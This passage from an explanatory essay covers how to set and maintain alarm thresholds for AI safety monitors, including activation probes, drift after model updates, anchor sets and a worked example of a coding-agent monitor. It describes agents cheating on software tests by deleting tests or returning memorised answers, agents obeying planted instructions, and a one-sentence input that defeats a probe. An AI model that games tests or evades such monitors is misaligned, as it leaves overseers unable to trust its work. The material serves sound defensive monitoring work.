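For similar reasons, thresholds set on curated prompts flagged too many real users, and Gemini thresholds set on short prompts failed on long ones. One of Gao's thresholds, set for a 10% false-alarm rate, produced a rate of nearly 20% on new tasks.

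A misplaced threshold can also change what a model writes. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, use a probe to stop models from reproducing their training data word for word. When the probe's response to a token exceeds the threshold, the system corrects the model's activations. They set the threshold at a quantile of the responses on a sample of text, which determines the share of tokens corrected on that sample but not on other text. If other text produces stronger responses, the system also corrects tokens it should have left alone, which can spoil useful predictions.

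### When the rule changes

A rule change can alter which cases are concerning even if users and the model behave exactly as before. In one of Sadhu and colleagues' examples, a bank is allowed to use simplified checks for dormant retail accounts below \$1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below \$5,000. Using them for a dormant account with \$2,500 is therefore a violation if the account is retail, but not if it is institutional. If the two limits are swapped, both verdicts reverse.

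The researchers wrote 200 sets of four cases like this, each set combining two versions of a rule with two situations. Every case included the rule in its text. A probe fitted on ordinary compliance cases had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Llama Guard 3, which doesn't take a rule as input, also scored 0.50. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.85 on 40 of the sets, so the task is solvable. The probe seems to respond to whether a situation sounds like a violation, regardless of what the rule allows.

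If the policy changed, such a probe would keep giving high scores to conduct that the new policy permits. Recomputing the 99th percentile wouldn't help, because that would move the threshold without changing which cases score highest. The team would have to relabel its cases under the new policy and check whether the score still separates violations from permitted conduct.

### Updates to the model

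An update can move a model's activations away from the direction that a probe measures. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54%.

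Some probes were also much more fragile than others. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. The unsafe-request probes held up even when Duan fine-tuned the model on refusals and safety. A developer therefore can't assume that training on a behaviour will ruin the probe for it, or that other probes will keep working.

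A small fall in AUROC can accompany a large fall in detection at a strict threshold. For Duan's high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median fall in detection at a 1% false-positive rate was 12 percentage points.

The information a probe detects usually remains in the activations after an update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated model's activations, they recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the relevant direction had moved rather than disappeared. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Robust*, report a much more severe failure, in which small simulated changes to a model's embeddings reduced a safety classifier's performance to chance. Simulated changes are weaker evidence than real updates, which may not move activations in the same way.

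### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

Checking AUROC after an update is not enough. The first example in this section suggests this, and tests on real updates confirm it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, researchers trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then kept the probes and thresholds fixed and replaced the model with its successor in 18 tests covering 16 public updates.

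The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the tests and fell by more than half in one other. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. All 18 probes were still sound by Duan's criteria, which use AUROC.

The false-positive rate rose most, from 1% to 15%, in the switch from Mistral-7B, a raw text predictor, to the version trained as an assistant. The detection rate also rose, from 40% to 79%. A later update to the assistant had the opposite effect with another probe. The false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous level, and the detection rate fell from 74% to 37%. These results are close to the last row of the earlier table. An operator might welcome the drop in alarms without realising that the monitor was missing most harmful prompts.

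Most of the failures came from updates to base models, but those tests also used different data and a different prompt format, so it is unclear how much the kind of update mattered. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on three datasets for the same number of steps. After 25 steps on general instructions, the false-positive rate was at most 1.6 times its target at any layer. After 25 steps on each of two datasets meant to make models safer, it reached 34 times the target with one and 21 times with the other. Developers therefore have a particular reason to check their monitors after safety fine-tuning.

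In most cases, the scores had roughly shifted and stretched. The researchers shifted and stretched the benign scores from before an update to match the new mean and standard deviation. This reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 tests. Shifting the scores without stretching them worked in only 73%, so an operator who tracks only the average score will miss some of the change in the false-positive rate.

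It is somewhat surprising that AUROC held up so well here, since Duan saw it fall in about half of fine-tuning cases. One likely reason is that these researchers chose the layer where each probe worked best, while Duan tested probes at six fixed layers. AUROC did fall further here at other layers. These researchers also trained on several times as many examples as Duan. The threshold still failed despite this more careful design.

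Another problem with an absolute threshold is that an update can change what the model does without changing the score. Karne found that Gemma answered about 29% of the most indirect requests above the threshold, but that figure holds for one version of one model. If the next version refuses more of these requests, the same score indicates less harm. Someone has to sample the new version's responses to find out.

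### Re-norming and the Flynn effect

The simplest remedy is re-norming, which means recomputing the percentile on a newer baseline. It works well if the baseline consists of known harmless cases. In nine of its tests, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* put 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and recomputed the 99th percentile. The false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target on average. Re-norming doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, though. For the Mistral assistant, the detection rate was 40% before the update and 35% after re-norming.

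Live traffic is a more convenient baseline because nobody has to store or label anything, but it is riskier. The researchers tried keeping the threshold at the same percentile of traffic, so if the old threshold exceeded 98.5% of traffic before the update, for example, the new one had to exceed 98.5% afterwards. This worked when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5% during the update, the extra harmful prompts took up the top ranks and pushed the threshold up. The monitor then caught 21% to 32% of harmful prompts, compared with 35% to 72% when the researchers used stored benign prompts. When the harmful share rose to 25%, it caught 4% to 7%.

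Intelligence testing has long had a similar problem. Publishers scale IQ tests to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. During the twentieth century, people in many countries did better on these tests than earlier generations had, a trend called the Flynn effect. Suppose the average rises by 6 points on the old norms. The share of people scoring below 70, a common cutoff in diagnosing intellectual disability, falls from 2.3% to 0.8%. New norms reset the average to 100 and the share to 2.3%, so nearly three times as many people are below the cutoff, although nobody's answers have changed. Someone with a score of 73 on the old norms has 67 on the new ones.

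Whether new norms are an improvement depends on what the cutoff is for. If a score below 70 means that a pupil is far behind classmates of the same age, the norms should be recent. But a rise in other people's scores is irrelevant if the cutoff is meant to identify people who can't manage everyday tasks without help.

The equivalent for a monitor is a model that gradually drifts towards concerning states. Suppose its scores keep the same normal curve, but the average rises by 0.1 every month as training continues, and the operator recomputes the 99th percentile each time. The number of alarms stays the same, but after a year the threshold has risen from 2.33 to 3.53. The original threshold would by then flag 13% of transcripts, and a transcript that only just triggers an alarm would have ranked in the top 0.02% at the start.

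The operator can limit the damage by recording the threshold over time. A threshold that has risen for twelve straight months is evidence that something has changed, even if the number of alarms has not. The CDC's body-mass-index charts avoid the problem by keeping the old norms, so an increase in obesity shows up as more children at or above the 95th percentile, the CDC's cutoff for obesity.

Flynn found that people who had taken both an older and a newer test scored higher against the older norms. He could not have detected this Flynn effect from new norms alone, because each new set resets the average to 100.

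### Equating and anchor sets

Exam boards make similar comparisons every year. They can't reuse the same questions indefinitely, because candidates would learn them, but a new version may be harder than the last. If the average falls from 70 to 66, either the exam was harder or the candidates were weaker. Boards can tell which by including some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both versions. If both years' candidates do equally well on the anchor items, the two groups are probably equally able and the new exam was harder.

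The board then converts scores from one version to the other, which is called equating. For two equally able groups, a simple method matches the means and standard deviations:

$$y = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x-\mu_X)$$

Here $x$ is a score on the old version, $y$ is the equivalent score on the new one, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on each version. Suppose the old exam had a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and the new one has a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 12. An old pass mark of 75 was half a standard deviation above the mean, so the new pass mark is $66 + 1.2 \times 5 = 72$. If the new candidates had done worse on the anchor items, the board would have attributed some of the fall in the mean to weaker candidates and lowered the pass mark less.

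A monitoring team can do the same with a frozen anchor set, a collection of transcripts that it stores permanently and rescores after every update. This is easier than equating exams because the team can run exactly the same text through both versions of a model, while a pupil who has taken one version of an exam may do better on the next because of practice. The formula is the same shift and stretch that reproduced most of the changes after real updates. If the harmless anchor transcripts had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before an update, and have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2 afterwards, a threshold of 2.33 becomes $0.8 + 1.2 \times 2.33 = 3.6$. Leaving it at 2.33 would flag about 10% of harmless transcripts if the scores are normally distributed.

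With enough transcripts, recomputing the quantile directly is safer, because the formula assumes that the update only shifted and stretched the scores. The formula is more useful for converting other scores. A team with a curve showing how often conversations are concerning at each score could use the formula to move the whole curve to the new scale. The resulting absolute readings would be provisional, and the team should check them against new labelled cases.

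Anchor sets also need concerning transcripts, because harmless ones can show only whether the false-positive rate has changed, not whether the monitor still detects anything. A hundred concerning transcripts would easily reveal a fall in the detection rate from 74% to 37%, but might not reveal a fall of five percentage points.

### What an anchor set can detect

The main benefit of an anchor set is that it helps to separate a change in the model's activations from a change in the traffic. The operator applies the old threshold to both the harmless anchor transcripts and live traffic, before deciding whether to re-norm:

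| Live flag rate | Anchor flag rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The update moved the scores |
| Rises | Unchanged | Users or the model are behaving differently |
| Unchanged | Rises | The update raised the scores, but live traffic changed in the opposite direction |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No change that affects these scores |

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* gives a rough idea of how well this works on real data. It compares how many stored benign prompts exceeded the old threshold before and after each update, across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. It treats the monitor as damaged if the count at least doubled or fell to half or less. This test identified 94% of the combinations in which the false-positive rate on other benign prompts had changed that much, and wrongly flagged 11% of the rest. A check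 based on AUROC identified only 2%.

Anchor transcripts can't show how an updated model will behave, because their text is fixed. If the new version lies more often, its scores on the old transcripts may stay the same. To detect the change, a team also needs a fixed set of tasks that each version attempts from scratch, with reviewers labelling the results. This takes more work than rescoring stored text, but it measures the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

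A rise in anchor scores is also ambiguous. The update may have changed the scale of the direction, so that the same representation gets a higher score, or the new model may represent ordinary requests in a more hostile or deceptive way. Equating treats the whole rise as a change of scale, so it would also remove any evidence that the model got worse. If the rise is large, a team should compare the two versions' behaviour on the fixed tasks before it adjusts the threshold.

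An anchor set can reveal changes only on the kinds of text it contains. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a frozen probe flagged ordinary benign prompts only 1.2 times as often as before, but it flagged 2.2 times as many prompts from XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous. A team whose anchor set contained only ordinary prompts would have concluded that little had changed. Hard negatives are therefore worth including, with their flag rate reported separately. The team also has to add new languages, products and types of task as they appear, and keep the original transcripts so that old and new versions remain comparable.

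Anchor transcripts also have to stay out of the training data, just as exam boards keep their anchor items secret. A model trained on them may give them unusual scores, and the team would then adjust the threshold for a change that doesn't affect other transcripts. Overlap can be hard to remove completely. Before fine-tuning Mistral-7B on one of the safety datasets, the researchers removed 7,598 examples whose prompts matched ones they were using to build or test the probe, but they later found more of their test prompts elsewhere in the remaining conversations.

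Guarantees computed from a baseline do not cover inputs chosen to lower the score. Sadhu and colleagues reversed 72% of one probe's correct flags by adding a single compliant-sounding sentence to the end of the text.

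## Combining the two kinds of threshold

A percentile threshold keeps the number of alarms predictable, and labelled outcomes show whether the alarms are worth reading. Exam boards can combine limits on the failure rate with an absolute standard by using Willem Hofstee's compromise method. Each judge names the lowest and highest pass marks they would accept, and the lowest and highest shares of candidates they would accept failing. The board averages the judges' answers and, after the exam, plots the share of candidates who would fail at each possible pass mark. It then draws a straight line from the point for the lowest pass mark and highest failure rate to the point for the highest pass mark and lowest failure rate, and sets the pass mark where the line crosses the curve.

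Masters and Al-Wardy (2021), in *Designing and developing an app to perform Hofstee cut-off calculations*, give an example with pass marks from 35 to 45 and failure rates from 6% to 18%. In this range, the curve rises in a straight line from 8% failing at a mark of 30 to 17% at 40. For a pass mark $c$, the two lines meet where

$$18 - 1.2(c-35) = 8 + 0.9(c-30)$$

This gives a pass mark of 37.6, at which about 15% fail.

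The pass mark from the Hofstee method depends on the judges' limits, which can change. Kim, Kang and Park (2022), in *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, tried the method on Korea's medical licensing exam, where the existing pass mark of 60% failed 3.4% of candidates. Fourteen judges' limits produced a pass mark of 65.0%, which would have failed 7.9%. The judges then did two rounds of a simplified Angoff exercise, in which they saw how many candidates would pass. When they answered Hofstee's questions again, the pass mark fell to 63.8% and the failure rate to 6.7%.

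Judges may also feel uncomfortable estimating acceptable failure rates, as they did in a study cited in *Setting and maintaining standards in multiple choice examinations* (Bandaranayake, 2008). A monitoring team should find it easier to estimate an acceptable alarm rate, because it can work one out from the hours its reviewers have.

### Hofstee's method for a monitor

The method needs one change for a monitor, because raising the threshold flags fewer conversations, whereas raising a pass mark fails more candidates. The line must run from the lowest threshold and lowest alarm rate to the highest of each. It then rises while the curve falls, so the two can meet only once.

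Take the invented monitor from the contrasting-groups example, which flags 6.64% of live conversations at a threshold of 2, 1.39% at 3 and 0.25% at 4. The team won't go below 2, because only 1.4% of conversations in the next band down are concerning. It won't go above 4, because most conversations above that score are concerning. It can review at most 3% of traffic, and wants to review at least 0.5% so that it keeps learning what high scores look like. If the curve is straight between 2 and 3, the threshold $t$ satisfies

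$$6.64 - 5.25(t-2) = 0.5 + 1.25(t-2)$$

The threshold is 2.94, and the monitor flags about 1.7% of conversations. About a quarter of those alarms are correct.

Now suppose twice as many conversations exceed every threshold. A fixed threshold of 2.94 would flag 3.4% of them. Keeping the alarm rate at 1.7% would require a threshold of about 3.5. Hofstee's method raises the threshold to 3.3 and flags 2.1%. *Modifying Hofstee standard setting for assessments that vary in difficulty* (Burr, Whittle and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the same pattern for harder and easier exams. The pass mark and the failure rate each change less than they would if the other were fixed.

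That is reasonable for an exam board that can't tell whether the exam was harder or the candidates were weaker, but less so for a monitor. Hofstee's method raises the threshold part of the way whatever caused the extra high scores. The threshold should probably rise further if they come from harmless traffic, and it shouldn't rise at all if they come from misbehaviour. A team that can read a sample of the new alarms should find out which case it is in.

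Burr and colleagues propose a version that replaces the judges' limits with ones based on the median mark. They justify this by showing that successive year groups of medical students did about equally well on repeated questions, so a lower median probably means a harder exam. This justification applies less well to monitors, because their traffic is seldom as stable as those year groups were.

### When the curve misses the box

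The four limits form a box on the graph, and the curve may not pass through it. If it doesn't, an exam board has to revise its limits or use another method, because it still needs a pass mark. A monitoring team can instead treat the lack of overlap as a finding.

If the curve passes above the box, even the highest acceptable threshold produces more alarms than the team can review. In the example, this would happen if the monitor flagged more than 3% of conversations at a threshold of 4. The team should read a random sample of those alarms. If most are correct, misbehaviour is more common than the team thought, and it needs to add reviewers or fix the model. If most are false, it needs a better monitor or a second stage of review. Raising the threshold until the queue is short enough would hide the problem in either case.

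If the curve passes below the box, even the lowest acceptable threshold flags almost nothing. The behaviour may be rare, or the monitor may be missing it. The team can check by running transcripts known to be concerning through the monitor. Lowering the threshold to fill the queue would only add conversations the team had already decided were not worth reading.

Even when the line and curve meet, the crossing point is harder to justify than the limits. The team can defend 2 and 4 with labelled conversations, and 3% with reviewers' hours. Its only reason to choose 2.94 over 2.8 or 3.1 is that it agreed on the procedure before seeing the result.

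### A different justification at each stage

A two-stage system can use a different kind of threshold at each stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes several systems that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one, a small language model screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger model. Anthropic set the larger model's threshold so that the model would flag 0.1% of WildChat if used alone, which is a norm-referenced rule. It set the small model's threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get past the safeguards. The small model's threshold therefore depends on known concerning cases, not on the share of ordinary traffic it flags.

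These choices suit what each stage does. An attack that the small model misses never reaches the larger model, while a false alarm from the small model only uses some extra computation. A false alarm from the larger model interrupts a user. The small model sent about 10% of traffic to the larger model, which would be intolerable as a refusal rate but is acceptable for a second check.

The two-stage system was set to 0.1% of WildChat, but it refused only 0.036% of Anthropic's production traffic in its first week. This was partly to be expected, because requiring both stages to flag an exchange can only lower the rate. But an earlier system with a single classifier, also set to 0.1% of WildChat, refused only 0.038%. WildChat therefore overstated how often these systems would refuse real users, whereas Dolly had understated it for Tehabsim and colleagues' detectors. Anthropic may have had room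 to lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

The final version replaces the small model with a linear probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives no rule for setting either threshold in the final system. It reports only the results of a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. During December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which is roughly one in 110 of the exchanges the classifier checked. The system needed about an eighth of the computation of the two-stage version without a probe.

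The 0.05% flag rate includes correct alarms, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. It doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed. The evidence on that comes from red-teaming, where about 198,000 attempts produced one method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

Combining a probe with a text classifier also seems to help. The probe and the classifier agreed less on how to rank red-teaming exchanges than two classifiers did, so the probe may catch attacks that a classifier misses. Since these exchanges were attempted attacks, the result doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier also make different mistakes on harmless exchanges, which is what matters for reducing false alarms.

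### A percentile chosen by its results

A percentile threshold can have an absolute justification. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how closely a language model keeps to its usual character as a helpful assistant. They took the model's average activation when it behaved normally and subtracted its average when it played other characters, such as a ghost or a pirate. Low values along this direction were associated with a moderately higher rate of harmful answers.

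They then used a threshold to change the model's activations instead of raising an alarm. If the component of an activation $h$ along the direction $v$ is below a threshold $\tau$, "activation capping" raises it to $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

The cap sets a minimum for an activation's component along $v$. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 2. An activation with a component of 0.5 gets an extra $1.5v$, which raises the component to 2. An activation with a component of 3 stays the same.

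Lu and colleagues tried caps at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of 912,000 responses, and varied the range of layers. For each setting, they measured harmful answers to 1,100 prompts that tried to make the model adopt a harmful character, and tested instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off. On the two models they tested, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing performance.

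The 25th percentile can't be read as a 25% false-alarm rate, because the 912,000 responses were mostly role-play and don't resemble ordinary traffic. It was also close to the average for the model's normal character. If normal responses are spread evenly around that average, the cap changes about half of them, though many only slightly. A monitor that raised an alarm that often would be useless, but the cap can acceptably intervene that often because it does little harm.

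An increase in harmful answers or a loss of ability would count against this threshold, so it is an absolute threshold written as a percentile. The reported improvement may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers measured it on the same tests they used to choose the best setting. Capping also leaves many harmful answers. Without it, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the models studied, and a 60% reduction would leave 26% to 35%.

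### Gao's audit of four monitors

Whichever kind of threshold a team chooses, it still has to work on new cases. Gao tested this in four settings. One used McKenzie and colleagues' task of recognising high-stakes messages, and another predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. The other two monitored agents, to predict whether they would carry out planted instructions or fail a task in a web browser. Gao set each threshold on harmless cases, with limits of 5% and 10% on false alarms, and then measured false alarms and detections on separate test cases. The table shows the main activation monitor in each setting:

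| What the monitor predicts | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | FPR and TPR at 5% limit | FPR and TPR at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes message | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| Refusal | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| Agent carries out planted instructions | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| Browser agent fails its task | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

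A monitor with an AUROC of 0.945 still missed half of the high-stakes messages. Even so, adding activations to a text-only monitor raised the share of these messages caught at the 5% limit from 38% to 64%. For planted instructions, adding activations did not improve detection at either limit.

Gao separates three requirements that these results could fail, since each failure has a different remedy.

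A team needs enough harmless cases to set a threshold. The browser-agent monitor failed because its 23 harmless cases were too few even for a 10% limit, regardless of its AUROC. Collecting more harmless cases would fix this.

The highest harmless scores also have to be lower than most of the concerning ones, which Gao calls tail separability. The refusal monitor had plenty of calibration cases but caught only 72% of refusals at the 5% limit, below the 80% Gao had required in advance. The safety margin built into the threshold could have caused some of the shortfall, so Gao also tried an ordinary quantile without the margin, which caught 75%. More calibration data would therefore have helped little, and the team would need a better score.

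The threshold has to work on new cases. For planted instructions, Gao used the fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores as the threshold for the 10% limit. On average, such a threshold should flag about 5% of new harmless cases, or about four of the 75 in the test, but it flagged 14. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the chance of flagging 14 or more would be about 0.2%. The two sets contained different user tasks, and the remedy is a baseline that better represents the tasks the monitor will be used on.

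A monitor can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. At the 5% limit, the planted-instructions monitor raised no false alarms in the test but caught only two of 38 concerning cases.

Gao also found that the monitor with the highest AUROC is not always the best choice. Training the refusal monitor to do well at false-positive rates up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% limit, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, and its false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This evidence is only suggestive, because Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

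None of the four monitors met all of Gao's requirements for a valid alarm policy. The two agent tests were small, and Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general.

### A monitor for a coding agent

Suppose a company's coding agent completes 20,000 tasks a week, and the company wants to know when it cheats on software tests. The agent might delete or skip a test, change the result that a test expects, or write code that recognises the test and returns a memorised answer. Reviewers can read 200 tasks a week, at 15 minutes each. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

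A reviewer has to read a whole task to judge it, so the team counts alarms per task and scores each task by its highest-scoring step. In October 2026, reviewers read 1,005 randomly chosen tasks, no two from the same code repository, without seeing the scores. They find cheating in five. The estimated base rate is 0.5% (95% confidence interval about 0.2% to 1.2%), or 100 tasks a week. The other 1,000 tasks become the calibration set.

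Five real cases are too few to measure detection, so the team builds tasks whose tests are very hard to pass honestly and collects 200 cases in which the agent cheated. It doesn't train the probe on any of them.

The simplest option is a single norm-referenced threshold. For a 1% limit on false alarms, the sample-size rule allows a threshold at the fifth-highest of the 1,000 harmless scores, which is 3.1. This threshold catches 130 of the 200 cheating tasks, or 65%. In a typical week, it would produce about 65 correct alarms and 100 false ones, which the reviewers can handle.

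The team wants to catch more, so it considers adding a second stage. Lowering the probe's threshold to 2.6 catches 160 of the 200 cheating tasks, but 15 of the 1,000 harmless tasks also exceed it. About 380 tasks a week would then need checking, nearly twice what the reviewers can read. A language model therefore compares the code changes in those tasks with the tests and forwards the suspicious ones to reviewers. The results vary by type of cheating:

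| Type of cheating | Cases | Caught by the probe | Caught by both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or skipping tests | 80 | 76 (95%) | 72 (90%) |
| Changing expected results | 70 | 60 (86%) | 54 (77%) |
| Returning memorised answers | 50 | 24 (48%) | 18 (36%) |
| All | 200 | 160 (80%) | 144 (72%) |

The overall rate of 72% depends on the mix of cases the team built. If most real cheating consists of memorised answers, the system will catch little more than a third of it.

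Only 15 harmless calibration tasks reached the second stage, too few to estimate how many harmless tasks it would forward. The team therefore runs the system for a week in November without acting on its alarms, and temporary reviewers read every task that scores above 2.6. They read 520 tasks instead of the expected 380, and find that 84 involve cheating and 436 are harmless. This puts the probe's false-positive rate at 2.2%, compared with 1.5% in calibration. The traffic may not have changed, because the calibration result of 15 out of 1,000 is compatible with a true rate from 0.8% to 2.5%.

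The second stage forwards 76 of the cheating tasks and 109 of the harmless ones, so 41% of its 185 alarms are correct. Reviewers spend about 37 minutes for each case of cheating they find. The company keeps both thresholds because the reviewers have time for this many alarms and, based on the labelled outcomes, it considers the alarms worth reading.

The detection rate is harder to check. Reviewers also read 200 random tasks from the 19,480 that scored 2.6 or lower, and find no cheating. This shows only, with 95% confidence, that there were at most about 290 missed cases that week, so the 200 cases that the team made itself are still the best evidence on detection.

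The company holds flagged code until a reviewer has read it. It also writes down limits on the weekly number of alarms, as a Hofstee panel would. If there are fewer than 100 alarms or more than 250 in a week, the team investigates the cause before it changes a threshold. After every model update, the team rescores a stored anchor set and repeats the tasks designed to tempt the agent to cheat.

### What a reviewer should ask

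Someone who has to judge this monitor without having built it should be able to get the following facts:

| Fact | Answer for the coding monitor |
|---|---|
| Alarm unit | One task, scored by its highest-scoring step |
| Baseline | 1,000 tasks from different repositories that reviewers judged harmless |
| Date | Baseline from October 2026, live check in November 2026 |
| Realised FPR | 2.2% for the probe, 0.55% after both stages |
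| TPR by type of case | 90% for deleted or skipped tests, 77% for changed results, 36% for memorised answers |
| Base rate | About 0.5% of tasks, with a range of 0.2% to 1.2% |
| After an alarm | A reviewer reads the task before the company accepts the code |

The unit used to count alarms can change the other answers. In the planted-instructions test, Gao counted false alarms per case of ten attempts, and the monitor that combined text and activations flagged 20% of harmless cases at the 10% limit. When Gao counted only one attempt per case and reset the threshold, the monitor flagged 12%. A reviewer who sees either figure without the unit can't tell how many false alarms to expect from an agent that retries its tasks.

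A breakdown by type matters for false alarms as well as detections. At the 5% limit in the same test, every correct alarm came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat service. The text-only monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but 14% of those in Slack. These percentages come from only two false alarms, too few to establish a rate for Slack, but they show that the overall rate can't be used in its place.

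The realised false-positive rate and the base rate are most useful together because, along with the detection rate, they determine precision. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the flag rate and the month of its shadow deployment but not the base rate of attacks in that traffic, so readers can't tell whether most of the flagged exchanges were attacks or harmless questions about chemistry and biology.

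How much harm each mistake does depends on what happens after an alarm. In the coding example, 109 honest tasks a week wait for a reviewer. If the company rejected flagged code automatically, it would throw away all 109 to stop 76 cases of cheating, and would probably want a stricter threshold. Intervention can also do harm even when the predictions are good. Gao cites research on a model that predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but whose interventions could make the agents less successful. A reviewer should therefore ask for results with the intervention in use, as well as the monitor's error rates.
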